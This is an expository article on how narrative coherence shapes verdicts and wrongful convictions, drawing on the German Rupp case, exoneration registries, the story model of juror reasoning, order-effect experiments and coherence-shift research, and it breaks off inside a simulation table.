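# Narrative coherence and wrongful convictions in legal fact-finding

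## How courts find facts and how their errors are discovered

A criminal court has to decide what happened, usually from incomplete and disputed evidence. Lawyers call this fact-finding, and the fact-finder may be a jury, a single judge or a panel of judges. A wrongful conviction here means the conviction of a person who did not commit the crime, even if the trial followed the rules. Psychologists who study jurors have found that they tend to accept the most coherent account. But a false account can also be coherent, as a German case from the 2000s shows.

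### The Rupp case

Rudolf Rupp, a 52-year-old Bavarian farmer, left his local pub one night in October 2001 and disappeared. His wife reported him missing. In *Bauer Rupp Reloaded*, the law professor Cornelius Nestler (2014) reconstructed the investigation from the case file. The first search failed, and eighteen months later the criminal police took over. They interviewed people around the family and heard rumours that the farm dogs might have eaten him and that one daughter had an aggressive boyfriend living in the house. In October 2003 the officer in charge considered whether Rupp had gone into hiding, killed himself or died by violence. He judged it most probable that the wife, both daughters and the boyfriend had killed him.

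Early on 13 January 2004 police took the four from their beds and questioned them separately. Officers talked to the boyfriend for more than three hours before they began to record his statement. The file records almost nothing of that conversation except that he at first denied certain things. At about 11:15 he said that Rupp had come home that night. The wife then described a quarrel in which she pushed her husband and he struck his head on a stone step. By 13:35 officers were confronting her with details from the boyfriend and one daughter that contradicted her account. That daughter had insisted that her father never came home. She confessed after officers told her that the other two had confessed. Her first version did not match theirs, but step by step she changed it to one that matched better. Her sister did not confess until ten days after the arrests.

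The account of how Rupp died kept changing. In July 2004 police confirmed press reports that the boyfriend had confessed to beating Rupp with a wooden board, according to China Daily's *German family 'fed father to dogs'* (2004). In the same agency report, a police spokesman conceded that there was "no concrete proof" that dogs had eaten the body. The indictment alleged that the four beat Rupp unconscious with a plank, cut him up, fed him to their dogs, boiled his head and sold his Mercedes for scrap, according to The Irish Times' *Retrial in case of farmer allegedly fed to his dogs*. In the judgment, the weapon was a hammer.

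All four withdrew their confessions and said police had pressured them. The regional court in Ingolstadt still convicted them in May 2005. The wife and the boyfriend each received eight and a half years for manslaughter, and the daughters received shorter sentences as accessories. There was no body and no trace of a killing, so the verdict rested on the confessions alone, as Nestler stresses.

In March 2009 surveyors found the Mercedes in the Danube with Rupp's body inside. The skeleton was whole except for the feet, which came away during the recovery. Nobody had cut him up, fed him to dogs or scrapped the car. At the retrial a defence lawyer, whose client had an IQ of 53, said he would not rule out that Rupp had driven drunk into the river. The court acquitted the family in 2011, as The Justice Gap's *More than a third of wrongful conviction cases features a false confession* recounts.

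Four people had told largely the same story, even though telling it did them serious harm, and its central claims were false. Much of their agreement arose because officers passed details from one suspect to the next during questioning.

### Who decides, and how sure they must be

Who decides the facts depends on the country and the seriousness of the charge. *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* (Toglia, Helm and colleagues, 2026) compares three systems. In the United States, a defendant who faces more than six months in jail can have a jury, typically of twelve citizens, whose verdict must be unanimous. In England and Wales, a jury of twelve hears the more serious cases and can convict by ten votes to two, while a judge or a panel of lay magistrates hears the rest. The Netherlands has no juries, and three professional judges decide serious cases by majority. Germany has no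 juries either, and a panel of judges convicted the Rupp family.

In all these countries the prosecution bears the burden of proof. The defendant generally does not have to prove anything, and the fact-finder should acquit if the evidence leaves the question of guilt open. The standard of proof is how sure the fact-finder must be to convict. American and English courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and Dutch judges must find guilt convincingly established, but neither standard is defined as a numerical probability.

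American and English trials are adversarial. The prosecution and defence each present evidence and cross-examine the other's witnesses, and the judge acts largely as a referee, although English judges also sum up the evidence for the jury. Dutch procedure is inquisitorial, meaning that the court is responsible for establishing what happened. In practice, the judges rely on a dossier of police reports, witness statements and expert opinions that the prosecutor's office assembles, and they rarely question witnesses at the hearing. An adversarial trial therefore depends heavily on whether the defence has the means to present a rival account, while an inquisitorial trial depends heavily on the quality of the dossier. The Rupp file, for example, contains suspects' statements that officers dictated to a typist, but no record of the hours of talk that led up to them.

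Many cases never reach trial. According to Toglia and colleagues, more than 90% of American criminal cases end in a guilty plea, usually in exchange for a lighter sentence or a lesser charge. In England and Wales, 70% to 80% of defendants plead guilty, for smaller sentence reductions. The Netherlands has no established guilty-plea system. A plea removes the stage at which a fact-finder would compare the prosecution's account with another, and some innocent people plead guilty. The journalist Harold Levy (2026), in *April 14*, reproduces an example from the American exoneration registry's annual report. Scores of people in Harris County, Texas, pleaded guilty to drug possession before laboratory results showed that they had not been carrying illegal drugs.

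### Coherence, truth and legal sufficiency

An account's coherence depends on how complete, consistent and plausible it is. An account is complete if it covers what needs explaining, such as the motive, the act and what happened afterwards. It is consistent if its parts do not contradict one another, and plausible if it fits what the fact-finder believes about how people behave and how the world works.

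The case against the Rupp family was fairly complete, since it explained why the man, his body and his car were missing. Repeated questioning made it more consistent than it had been on the first morning. Its plausibility is harder to judge from a distance, but investigators who had already heard the rumours about the dogs and the boyfriend evidently found it likely enough.

None of this bears directly on truth, which depends only on what happened. True accounts often make poor stories. If Rupp did drive into the Danube by accident, the true account had no witness, motive or physical evidence to support it until the surveyors came along, and the prosecution's version seemed more detailed by comparison.

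Legal sufficiency is the separate question of whether the evidence, if believed, is enough to support a conviction for the offence charged. American defendants commonly challenge sufficiency by asking the judge to dismiss the charges. A vivid story is legally insufficient if the prosecution has no evidence for an essential part of it. In the Rupp case, by contrast, the confessions were legally sufficient once believed, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice let the convictions stand.

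### How errors come to light

An exoneration officially clears a convicted person because of new evidence of innocence. This evidence usually has to come from outside the story the court accepted. The discovery of Rupp's body is an extreme example, as is a supposed murder victim turning up alive.

DNA testing is the best-known way that wrongful convictions are discovered. Levy (2026), in *April 29; National Registry*, quotes the registry's summary of the case of six Illinois men convicted in 1988 and 1989 over the fatal stabbing of a man in Chicago. According to the registry, false confessions were among the causes, and two detectives had used violence to extract confessions and coerced witnesses into false identifications. DNA testing excluded all six men as sources of the profile found on the murder weapons. They were exonerated in 2025, after serving a combined total of more than 110 years.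 One had already died in prison.

Some wrongful convictions are discovered when the real culprit confesses. In 1998 a court convicted Sherman Townsend over a home invasion in Minneapolis because a man in the neighbourhood had told police he was certain he had seen Townsend running from the house. Townsend later met this witness in prison, where the man admitted that he had committed the crime himself and had named Townsend to mislead the police. Without that meeting the error would probably never have been discovered, because no physical evidence had tied Townsend to the house.

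In other cases no crime took place. Patience Frazier pleaded guilty to manslaughter in Nevada after prosecutors accused her of inducing an abortion with drugs. Testimony at a later hearing indicated that nobody could say whether there had been signs of life after birth, and an addiction specialist found no evidence that anything she did had caused a stillbirth. Of the 97 American exonerations recorded for 2025, 31 involved no crime.

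European cases follow a similar pattern, though DNA evidence plays a smaller role. In *European exonerations*, Schneider, Geven and Schell-Leugers (2026) analysed 144 cases and could establish whether a crime had occurred in 130 of them. No crime had occurred in 39. Among the 91 cases with a real crime, DNA played a part in 20 exonerations, and the authorities identified the actual perpetrator in 54. In 36 the culprit remains unknown, so innocence had to be shown by discrediting the original evidence, such as a witness's testimony or an expert's report.

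Most errors probably leave nothing of this kind behind. DNA helps only where the culprit left biological material and someone kept it. Ordinary appeals also correct few errors, because American appeal courts check whether the trial followed the law and generally do not reassess witnesses' credibility. Toglia and colleagues report that of the first 200 people exonerated by DNA in the United States, only 28 had won any relief on appeal. The appeal courts upheld the other convictions, often citing "overwhelming" evidence of guilt.

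Reopening a closed case is even harder. Dutch law requires new evidence that the judges did not have. Goeken and Mansouri (2024) report in *Falsche Verurteilung im Badewannenmord und Wiedergutmachungsmöglichkeiten* that applications in Germany face very high hurdles and seldom succeed, and that detailed studies of wrongful verdicts there are rare. Schneider and colleagues found that exonerations came an average of 11.8 years after conviction. A person with a short sentence has usually left prison long before then and has less reason to keep contesting the conviction.

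Even a recognised error can be forgotten. *Convicting the Innocent in Belgium* (De Beuf and Otgaar, 2026) reports 28 exoneration cases between 1830 and 1963, involving 33 people, found by searching the official gazette and old newspapers. Some Belgian lawyers and journalists have nevertheless maintained that their country has no wrongful convictions, and the European registry has found no Belgian exoneration for any conviction since 1970.

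### Three collections of known errors

Three American universities run the largest collection, the US National Registry of Exonerations, which covers exonerations since 1989. It held more than 3,800 cases in April 2026. Its annual report, published that month, counted 97 exonerations for 2025, the lowest figure in any of its annual reports since 2013. That total will rise as the registry learns of more cases; the figure for 2024 has already risen from 147 to 158. Official misconduct, such as hiding evidence from the defence or tampering with witnesses, appeared in 70 of the 97 cases, and false or misleading forensic evidence in 39.

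The Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University's law school keeps a narrower list, limited to exonerations through DNA testing, and has documented 455 so far. More than 100 involved a false confession, and nearly all of those confessions contained details that prosecutors argued only the culprit could have known.

Researchers founded the newest collection, the European Registry of Exonerations (EUREX), in 2024. It excludes the United Kingdom, which has its own registry, and counts only people whose convictions had become final. On 2 December 2026, The Justice Gap reported that EUREX listed more than 150 people in 20 countries, who had lost a combined 970 years of freedom.

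The table compares recorded causes. The American percentages come from the 3,797 cases that Toglia and colleagues analysed. The European percentages are the December 2026 figures, except for the official misconduct share, which comes from the 144 cases in the June 2026 paper by Schneider and colleagues.

| Recorded cause | US registry | EUREX |
|---|---|---|
| False accusation or perjury | 65% | 35% |
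| Official misconduct | 61% | 17% |
| False or misleading forensic evidence | 29% | 24% |
| Inadequate legal defence | 28% | not recorded |
| Mistaken eyewitness identification | 27% | 23% |
| False confession | 13% | 35% |

The American column adds up to far more than 100% because about 80% of the cases have more than one cause, and the average is 2.2. The registry often records a single piece of conduct under several headings. For example, when a detective beats a confession out of a suspect, it records both a false confession and official misconduct.

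The two columns are not a reliable comparison of American and European justice. EUREX relies on newspapers, published judgments and other public sources because most European court files are closed, and Schneider and colleagues say their figure for misconduct is almost certainly too low. They also point out that all of EUREX's founders specialise in false confessions, so they may have come across more of them.

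None of these collections is a random sample of wrongful convictions. Homicide makes up 56% of the European cases and murder 37% of the American ones, partly because long sentences give people a reason to keep fighting their convictions and because the press covers such cases. A single scandal can also account for a large share of the cases. In 2022 the American registry recorded 105 drug exonerations, 99 of them from Cook County, Illinois, where a Chicago police sergeant and other officers had planted drugs and weapons on people. In the British registry, 97 of the 420 cases from England and Wales come from the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software made honest branch managers appear to have stolen money. For these reasons, nobody can calculate the rate of wrongful conviction directly from a registry.

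De Beuf and Otgaar note that most of the recorded factors are correlates of wrongful conviction. Their frequency in exoneration cases does not by itself show that they caused the convictions. To show that a factor makes a wrongful conviction more likely, researchers have to compare exonerations with accurate convictions, or with near misses, in which prosecutors charged an innocent person but the mistake was caught before conviction.

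## Reaching a verdict: how jurors build and compare stories

The judges in the Rupp case had to turn a file of separate statements into one account of a night in October 2001. Jurors do similar work without the file. They hear from one witness after another, each of whom knows only part of what happened, and testimony about the same minute may come days apart. The best-known theory of how they do this is the story model of the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie. In *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1987) divided a juror's work into three stages: building a story from the evidence, learning the possible verdicts, and choosing the verdict that fits the story best. Their central claim is that jurors decide based on this story rather than the original evidence.

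Lance Bennett and Martha Feldman had already argued in *Reconstructing Reality in the Courtroom* (1981) that the structure of an account affects whether people believe it. In *Narrative, Truth, and Trial*, the law professor Griffin (2013) quotes their warning that people may reject a well-documented account because it is badly put together, and that a well-made story can sway them even when evidence is lacking.

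### The Johnson case

Several of the experiments use a real American murder trial, Commonwealth v. Johnson. Pennington and Hastie (1980) summarised the evidence in *Representation and Inference in Juror Reasoning*. Frank Johnson and Alan Caldwell were drinking in Gleason's Bar one afternoon when a woman asked Johnson for a lift and he agreed. Caldwell became angry, pulled out a straight razor and threatened to kill him. Johnson left and spent the rest of the afternoon and early evening with his wife and six children. At some point he put a fishing knife in his pocket. He said he often carried it to keep it away from the children. Late in the evening his friend Dennis Clemens suggested a drink at Gleason's. Johnson told him about the argument and said he was reluctant, but they went, and looked around outside for Caldwell's car before going in.

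Caldwell arrived about an hour later. The two men went outside, which Johnson said was Caldwell's idea, and Caldwell took off his watch on the way. He punched Johnson and knocked him against a wall. Johnson said that Caldwell then drew the razor and threatened to kill him, but some witnesses saw no razor. Johnson pulled out the knife, and either he stabbed Caldwell or Caldwell lunged onto it. Caldwell died of the wound. The pathologist found a razor in Caldwell's left rear pocket.

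The prosecution argued that Johnson had gone home for the knife and come back to kill Caldwell. Johnson claimed self-defence.

### Building the story

Jurors fill the gaps in such evidence using what they know about similar events and what they expect a complete story to contain: an event that starts things off, a person's goal, the actions taken to pursue it, and the consequences. Episodes of this form can sit inside larger ones, as the afternoon quarrel does in the story of the killing. When the evidence leaves out part of an episode, jurors notice and infer what is missing. In the Johnson case, the goal was in doubt. Only Johnson could say directly why he had the knife with him that night, so a juror who distrusted him had to infer the reason.

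Pennington and Hastie showed a three-hour filmed re-enactment of the trial to 60 people from a Boston jury pool, and asked each to reach a verdict and talk aloud about it. One juror, who was firmly for first-degree murder, reasoned from what he or she would do that somebody threatened with a razor would never go back to the same place except for revenge. The juror thought Johnson knew that Caldwell would still have the razor, and that a friend would be little help against it. In this juror's story, the threat humiliated Johnson, who planned his revenge, fetched the knife and returned to find Caldwell.

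Another juror used nearly the same episodes to build a story of self-defence. Johnson had taken his family to the park, come home and eaten supper, which suggested he was calm. If he had wanted revenge, he would have gone straight back. In this story, he took the knife because he was afraid of Caldwell, and he returned to the bar because Clemens asked him and he liked going there. The juror saw the quarrel and the evening out as separate chains of events that happened to meet.

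Jurors' backgrounds affected which version seemed natural to them. According to an article from Alaska's Geophysical Institute, jurors from conventional upper-middle-class backgrounds tended to assume that the defendant had gone home for the knife, since people they knew did not carry weapons when they went out for a drink. Working-class jurors more readily accepted that a man might routinely carry one. Both groups had heard the same testimony, but it left open whether he had gone home for the knife or already had it with him, and that largely decided whether the killing looked premeditated.

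### From story to verdict

At the end of the trial the judge explains the possible verdicts. In the Johnson case these were first-degree murder, second-degree murder, manslaughter and not guilty by reason of self-defence. The juror has to learn, usually from a single hearing, who must have acted, in what state of mind, in what circumstances and with what actions for each verdict to apply. First-degree murder, for instance, required premeditation, and the revenge story included a plan made at home, which met this requirement.

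The juror then compares the story with these definitions. Hastie and Pennington, in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, call the closeness of the match "goodness of fit". In their example of the struggle outside the bar, if self-defence requires that the defendant was unable to escape, the juror must decide whether being "pinned against a wall" is close enough. If the accepted story does not satisfy every element of an offence beyond reasonable doubt, the juror should find the defendant not guilty.

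This stage produces its own errors. The judge told jurors that a person claiming self-defence must have exhausted all means of avoiding combat. Many of them interpreted this by imagining what Johnson should have done that evening, and concluded that he should never have gone to the bar. That reading would deny him the right to self-defence merely for being there, which is not the law. Jurors also carry ready-made stories about crimes. For many, a kidnapping involves a stolen child and a ransom note, and they convict less often when the facts meet the legal definition but don't fit that story.

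### What makes a story acceptable

According to Hastie and Pennington (1996) in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, whether a juror accepts a story depends on its coverage and coherence. Coverage is how much of the trial evidence the story accounts for. Coherence combines the consistency, plausibility and completeness already described. Uniqueness, meaning that there is no other coherent story, and goodness of fit both increase the juror's confidence.

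Neither story in the Johnson case passes every test easily. The self-defence story has good coverage, since it accounts for the evening with the family, the search for Caldwell's car and Caldwell's punch. A juror who believes the murder story has to treat much of this as irrelevant or as Johnson's invention. But the self-defence story is less consistent. If Caldwell had drawn his razor, it is hard to explain why it was in his back pocket when he died, and the juror must also suppose that some witnesses didn't see the razor.

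Completeness favours the prosecution, because Hastie and Pennington count a story as less complete when it leaves the links between episodes to coincidence. In the murder story, a single motive connects the threat, the knife and the return. In the self-defence story, Johnson happened to have a knife, a friend happened to suggest that bar, and Caldwell happened to come in. Coincidences are common in real life, so this test can count against a true account. Plausibility depends on what the juror thinks a frightened man would do. Since both stories are reasonably coherent, neither is unique, and a juror who has considered both should feel less sure of either.

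Uniqueness matters particularly to innocent defendants, because they often have no rival story to offer. The Rupps, for example, could not say where the farmer had gone. Hastie (2008), in *What's the story*, notes that in many criminal trials the defence only attacks the prosecution's story and offers none of its own. Jurors then construct one story, and their confidence depends on how coherent it is and how well it fits the offence. Hastie also cites an experiment by McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) in which a weak prosecution case led to more guilty verdicts when a weak defence story followed it than when the defence told no story.

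### Do stories cause verdicts or justify them?

In the first main study linking jurors' stories to their verdicts, *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, Pennington and Hastie (1986) interviewed people from jury pools who had watched a filmed murder trial and reached individual verdicts. Jurors who chose different verdicts told different stories about what had happened, but they did not differ systematically in how they understood the verdict categories or applied the standard of proof. The method's weakness is that asking people to explain a verdict may prompt them to compose a story they had not used to reach it.

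A memory experiment dealt with that problem. OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011) describes how participants read 119 statements from the Johnson case, gave a verdict and then took an unexpected recognition test. Those who had voted guilty recognised more statements from the prosecution story. They also falsely recognised more statements that followed from that story but had never appeared. Those who had voted not guilty did the same with the defence story. Nobody had asked participants for a story, so they had apparently formed one unprompted. But they might still have chosen a verdict on other grounds and then built a story to justify it to themselves.

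To separate these possibilities, Pennington and Hastie varied how easy each story was to build without changing its content. They played a tape of 100 sentences from the Johnson case to 130 college students acting as mock jurors, and asked them to choose between murder and not guilty. Fifty sentences supported each side, and the prosecution always went first. Each side's sentences came either in story order, following the original events, or in witness order, following the testimony at the real trial. The table gives the share of participants who voted guilty.

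| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

The same hundred sentences thus led to a conviction rate of 78% when only the prosecution's evidence was in story order, and 31% when only the defence's was. Averaged over the other side's order, story order raised the conviction rate by 21.5 percentage points when the prosecution used it and lowered it by 25.5 when the defence did. These results are the strongest evidence that stories help to cause verdicts, because making a story easier to build should not have changed the decision if people composed stories only after deciding.

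Participants may have rated evidence in story order as stronger simply because they remembered it better. Later experiments, which Pennington and Hastie published in 1992, count against that explanation. The ease of building a story again affected verdicts, although memory for the evidence was equal in all conditions. The confidence ratings are harder to explain. Participants who heard both sides in story order were the most confident, whichever verdict they chose. Uniqueness should have made them less confident, because they had two easy stories to choose between. The researchers had not predicted this result.

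The 1992 experiments also varied when participants judged the case. Some gave one judgment after hearing all the evidence, and the story model described their judgments better than formulas that add up the evidence or update a probability. Others gave a judgment after each block of evidence, and a simple formula that adjusts the last rating for each new item described their judgments well. Whether people build stories therefore depends partly on the task. Real jurors normally give one verdict at the end, which favours story-building.

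### Students, tapes and jury rooms

Critics of jury research object that a student listening to a tape differs greatly from a juror at a murder trial. Nobody goes to prison if the student is wrong, and a hundred selected sentences leave out most of what makes evidence hard to follow. The interview studies partly answer this objection because their participants came from real jury pools. Hastie and Pennington report that almost every mock juror in their citizen samples followed the story-building strategy, though a few skipped parts of it. They also concede that they had not studied extremely violent crimes or cases with racial or political overtones, and many wrongful convictions come from such cases.

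Short taped summaries may understate jurors' need for stories, since a long trial with contradictory witnesses presumably gives them more to organise. But the order experiment does not show whether a 47-point difference would persist after weeks of testimony and two competent closing speeches.

Another objection is that the participants decided alone, while juries deliberate. Deliberation matters less if most cases are settled before it begins. In the Chicago Jury Project, Kalven and Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials and found that the majority on the first ballot got its verdict over 90% of the time. The story model is a theory of how jurors arrive at that first vote, so it explains less of the outcome when the vote is split. Griffin describes the Wisconsin trial of Mark Jensen, where jurors were divided between conviction, acquittal and indecision at an early vote but convicted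 him after 32 hours. She argues that discussion can expose assumptions, because jurors bring different stock stories to the same evidence.

### Where the credibility of witnesses comes in

A story can be coherent even when the people who supplied its parts are unreliable. Hastie and Pennington think jurors give too little weight to the credibility of sources and too much to the consistency and plausibility of the whole story. They advise judges to instruct juries more carefully on credibility and the strength of each inference. On this view, jurors' neglect of credibility is a human failing that the model correctly describes.

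The model is also vague about when jurors judge credibility. Hastie writes of a story that explains the items a juror "has accepted as credible and relevant", which suggests that jurors vet the witnesses before building a story. But in Pennington and Hastie's 1992 experiments, the ease of building a story changed how much effect evidence about credibility had, which suggests that the two processes are more closely connected.

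Credibility can also be part of the story. At the murder trial of the American football star O.J. Simpson in 1995, the defence argued that a racist detective, convinced of Simpson's guilt, had planted blood and a glove. Hastie and Pennington describe this as a story about how the evidence came into existence. Jurors who accepted it could explain the bloodstains without believing that Simpson had killed anyone. The Rupp family needed a similar story, one that attributed four confessions to what officers had said to the suspects. If coverage includes explaining why each witness said what they did, the objection is much weaker. The experiments do not show that jurors look for such explanations unless a lawyer prompts them to.

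### Sums, probabilities and arguments

Other researchers describe verdicts without stories, using algebraic models in which a juror gives each item of evidence a value and a weight, then combines them into an overall judgment of guilt. Hastie and Pennington accept that such formulas can predict judgments well, but object that they show little of how a juror understands the evidence. The knife in Johnson's pocket has no fixed value, since it suggests revenge in one story and habit or fear in the other. The two approaches are compatible if the formula summarises the result and the story explains how the juror reached it.

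Bayesian accounts treat guilt as a probability. The juror starts with an estimate and revises it with each new item, according to how much more likely that item is if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. In the 1992 experiments, this was a poor description of people who judged once at the end. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, found more support for it when people judged item by item. They asked participants how likely each item was under guilt and under innocence, then calculated the probability of guilt those answers implied. Step-by-step judgments generally agreed with the calculation, but judgments on a whole set of evidence sometimes did not. When the defence came last, participants judging the whole set put the probability of guilt at 50% on average, while their own answers implied 63%. The researchers acknowledge that the repeated questions about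 probability may have helped the step-by-step group to reason in this way.

Legal scholars have developed a third rival, close to the story model. Michael Pardo and Ronald Allen argue that fact-finders ask which of the available explanations best accounts for the evidence. Griffin illustrates the idea with the Jensen case. Julie Jensen died of poisoning in 1998. She had left a neighbour a letter naming her husband as the first suspect if anything happened to her. The prosecution said he had murdered her, and he said she had killed herself and framed him. Under Pardo and Allen's account, jurors would ask whether murder or suicide better explains the letter and the rest of the evidence.

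Griffin criticizes the story model for leaving out part of the trial. Lawyers tell stories in opening statements and direct examination, but they largely argue in cross-examination and closing speeches. She thinks jurors also do both, assembling stories and then asking, more analytically, which version was more likely to produce the evidence they have heard. She still thinks stories can mislead jurors, because a story's appeal comes from its structure, which is much the same in fiction and in fact, and because jurors often judge intuitively before they analyze. But if jurors can also reason analytically, courts have some scope to encourage them to do so.

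The Boston interviews partly support her. The juror who chose self-defence spent more effort on refuting the revenge story than on confirming the alternative, and argued mainly by contradiction, reasoning that a man who is avoiding someone is not hunting him. In doing so, the juror was testing a story rather than building one. It is less clear how many jurors go this far. Hastie asked 20 students to think aloud about civil claims for punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a chronological narrative, three organised their answers by the legal elements, and two did neither. Only one of the 20 fully considered every element the judge had listed.

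### Does it matter who speaks last?

The order experiment concerned the sequence of evidence within each side's case, but courts must also decide which side goes last. English rules allow the defendant to make final representations, whereas in American federal trials the prosecution gets a rebuttal after the defence's closing argument. Some earlier experiments on the order of the two sides found that the first side benefited, while others found a recency effect, in which the evidence heard last counts for more.

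Qiao and Lagnado suspected that the effect of evidence order depended on when people had to judge. They wrote a case with four items of evidence for each side, loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English mother convicted of murdering her two sons and later cleared. About half of the 159 participants gave a judgment after every item. This group put the probability of guilt at 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did, and their verdicts shifted too. The others judged only after each side's four items, and the order of the sides made no significant difference to their judgments. In a second study, with 93 participants in the analysis, people judged the first side item by item and the second as a block, and again there was no recency effect.

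This would be expected if people who judge the evidence as a whole fit it into a story, where the order of the items matters less than how they connect. However, the study was not designed to decide between the story model and its rivals. Finding no effect in groups of this size also does not prove that order is harmless, and judging eight short items is very different from judging a full trial.

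### Professional judges

Most experiments use lay people, although judges decide the facts in Germany, the Netherlands and many English and American cases. Kalven and Zeisel found that judges and juries agreed on the verdict in 78% of the trials they examined. The jury was more lenient in 19% and harsher in 3%. We cannot tell from these figures whether judges reason as jurors do.

Hastie and Pennington observed four trial judges working through two of their test cases. Like jurors, the judges summarised the evidence as narratives. But they knew the legal elements from the start and looked for evidence on the decisive ones, and they spent more time than jurors on credibility and the strength of each inference. At the end, they compared the case with others they remembered and rarely checked the elements one by one. A judge might decide, for example, that a case was a typical barroom brawl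 and so not first-degree murder. Knowledge of past cases makes this quick, but an unusual innocent explanation may not fit any of the stories a judge already knows. With only four judges, these findings are suggestive at most.

The evidence on order effects is better. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) recruited 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 lay people in Poland. Each read summaries of six real cases, with one half of the evidence pointing to guilt and the other to innocence, and rated the suspect's guilt from 1 to 10. Whichever half came last had more influence on the final rating. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in the overall size of this effect, and so no sign that professional experience protects against it. The prosecutor and attorney groups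 were too small to rule out a modest advantage, however, and the effect varied between groups from case to case.

For half the cases, participants also rated the suspect after the first part. In these cases, they moved further towards the opposite conclusion when the second part contradicted the first. Preliminary ratings alone do not explain the Polish study's recency effect, because Qiao and Lagnado's participants who judged whole sets of evidence also gave a rating between the two sets, and the order had no significant effect on their judgements. The Polish participants read the booklets at home, so the researchers could not check that they read the two parts in the right order. In a laboratory follow-up, Wojciechowski and colleagues found both effects again in the first round of testing.

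## Weighing ambiguous evidence: how a leaning changes the evidence

As people move towards a verdict, they rate the items of evidence that favour it as stronger and the items against it as weaker, even when the items are unrelated. Psychologists call this a coherence shift. Formulas that add up the evidence do not account for it, because they treat the strength of each item as fixed. The shift helps to explain how people can disagree about an evenly balanced case and all feel confident.

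### The Quest case

Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked 54 students to judge a fictional libel suit. Quest, a software company, was struggling when Jack Smith, a dissatisfied shareholder, posted a negative message about it on an investors' bulletin board. The share price collapsed, and Quest went bankrupt and then sued Smith. The two sides disagreed on six points: whether the message was well founded, whether the message or bad management had ruined the company, whether Smith acted from spite, whether he had broken a company rule, whether the law should regulate speech on the internet, and whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it does not.

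Before hearing of Quest, the students rated equivalent questions about unrelated people and companies on a scale from −5 to 5. They then read the case, gave a verdict and rated the same points again as arguments in the lawsuit. The researchers converted the ratings into a score that was positive when a student favoured Quest's position. They set aside six students who changed sides during the experiment.

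Of the remaining 48, 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith. Before reading the case, the future Quest supporters had averaged 0.37 and the future Smith supporters −0.20, a difference that was not statistically significant. Afterwards the averages were 1.42 and −1.56. Of the 21 correlations among the six points and the verdict, 2 were significantly positive at first and 20 by the end. The students at first found both the newspaper and the telephone comparison mildly apt, but after the verdict those who accepted one tended to reject the other. Three-quarters of the students chose one of the top two points on a five-point confidence scale.

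People do not seem to notice the change. In a later experiment, Holyoak and Simon asked students to recall their original ratings. Those who had decided for Smith remembered ratings that averaged −0.81, but their actual ratings had averaged −0.34.

### Before a verdict, and without one

The psychologist Leon Festinger argued that people re-evaluate their options only after committing to a decision, to feel better about it. To test this, Holyoak and Simon told some of the students to wait for another judge's ruling before deciding, and had them rate the arguments in the meantime. Nearly all of the shift had already happened before they decided. However, these students had first stated which way they leaned, which might have committed them.

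In *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001) addressed this objection with three experiments. In the first, half of the 50 students rated the arguments before anyone asked for their leaning, and their ratings shifted as much as the other half's. In the second, 125 students thought they were in a study of memory for legal arguments, and nobody mentioned a decision until later. In the third, 166 students expected either to decide the case, to hear more about it from another student, or to explain the arguments to someone else. Ratings in these three groups also shifted by similar amounts.

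The table shows the difference in average score between students who eventually found for Quest and those who found for Smith.

| Task while reading | Before the case | After reading it | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the decision | 0.80 | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| Memorise the arguments | 0.77 | 2.18 | 2.67 |
| Decide, learn more or explain | 0.32 | 2.03 | 2.50 |

Another 25 students rated the questions twice without seeing the case, and their ratings did not shift. Repetition alone therefore does not cause the shift, and neither does the need to defend a public decision. But people who read about a quarrel often take a side without being asked, so a private leaning could still be the cause.

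Simon, Snow and Read later studied coherence shifts in a 2004 paper. Simon and Read (2023) report in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning* that, in this and later work, the people whose ratings shifted most were also the most confident in their conclusions.

The shifts are not always large. In the Quest case, each side's average moved by more than a point. *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017) used a criminal case about money stolen from a company safe, and there the ratings moved towards the verdict by only 0.42 points in one study and 0.57 in another, or 4% to 5% of the scale. The shifts also fade after some time (Engel and Glöckner, 2014, *Role Induced Bias in Court*), but jurors usually vote soon after weighing the evidence.

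### How a small advantage spreads

Holyoak and Simon attribute the shift to constraint satisfaction, a process in which many beliefs adjust to one another at once until they fit together as well as they can. In a computer model of this process, each claim is a node with an activation between −1 (firmly rejected) and 1 (firmly accepted). Claims that support each other have a positive link, and claims that conflict have a negative one. Influence runs both ways along each link, so a belief in guilt can strengthen acceptance of the evidence that supports it.

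The philosopher Paul Thagard's model ECHO, which he designed to simulate how people choose between competing explanations, works in this way. In each cycle, the program calculates every node's net input by multiplying the activation of each linked node by the weight of the link and adding up the results. It then updates all the nodes together:

- If the net input is positive, new activation = old activation × (1 − decay) + net input × (1 − old activation).
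- If the net input is negative, new activation = old activation × (1 − decay) + net input × (old activation + 1).

Decay pulls each node back towards zero. The final bracket in each formula makes the changes smaller as a node approaches 1 or −1.

An invented theft case has six nodes, two for the verdicts and four for the evidence. An eyewitness and a matching car support "guilty", while an alibi and a clean record support "innocent". Each item of evidence has a link of 0.10 to the verdict it supports, the two verdicts have a link of −0.20 to each other, and decay is 0.05. Holyoak and Simon used the same values in their simulation. The items of evidence have no links to each other. The juror finds the eyewitness slightly convincing, at 0.20, and has no view on anything else.

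In the first cycle, the eyewitness raises "guilty" to 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02. In the second, "guilty" adds 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002 to the car and 0.02 × −0.20 = −0.004 to "innocent". In the third, "innocent" is below zero, so it lowers the alibi and the clean record by 0.0004 each, and one mildly persuasive witness has now affected every item in the case.

| Node | Start | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 10 | Settled |
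|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
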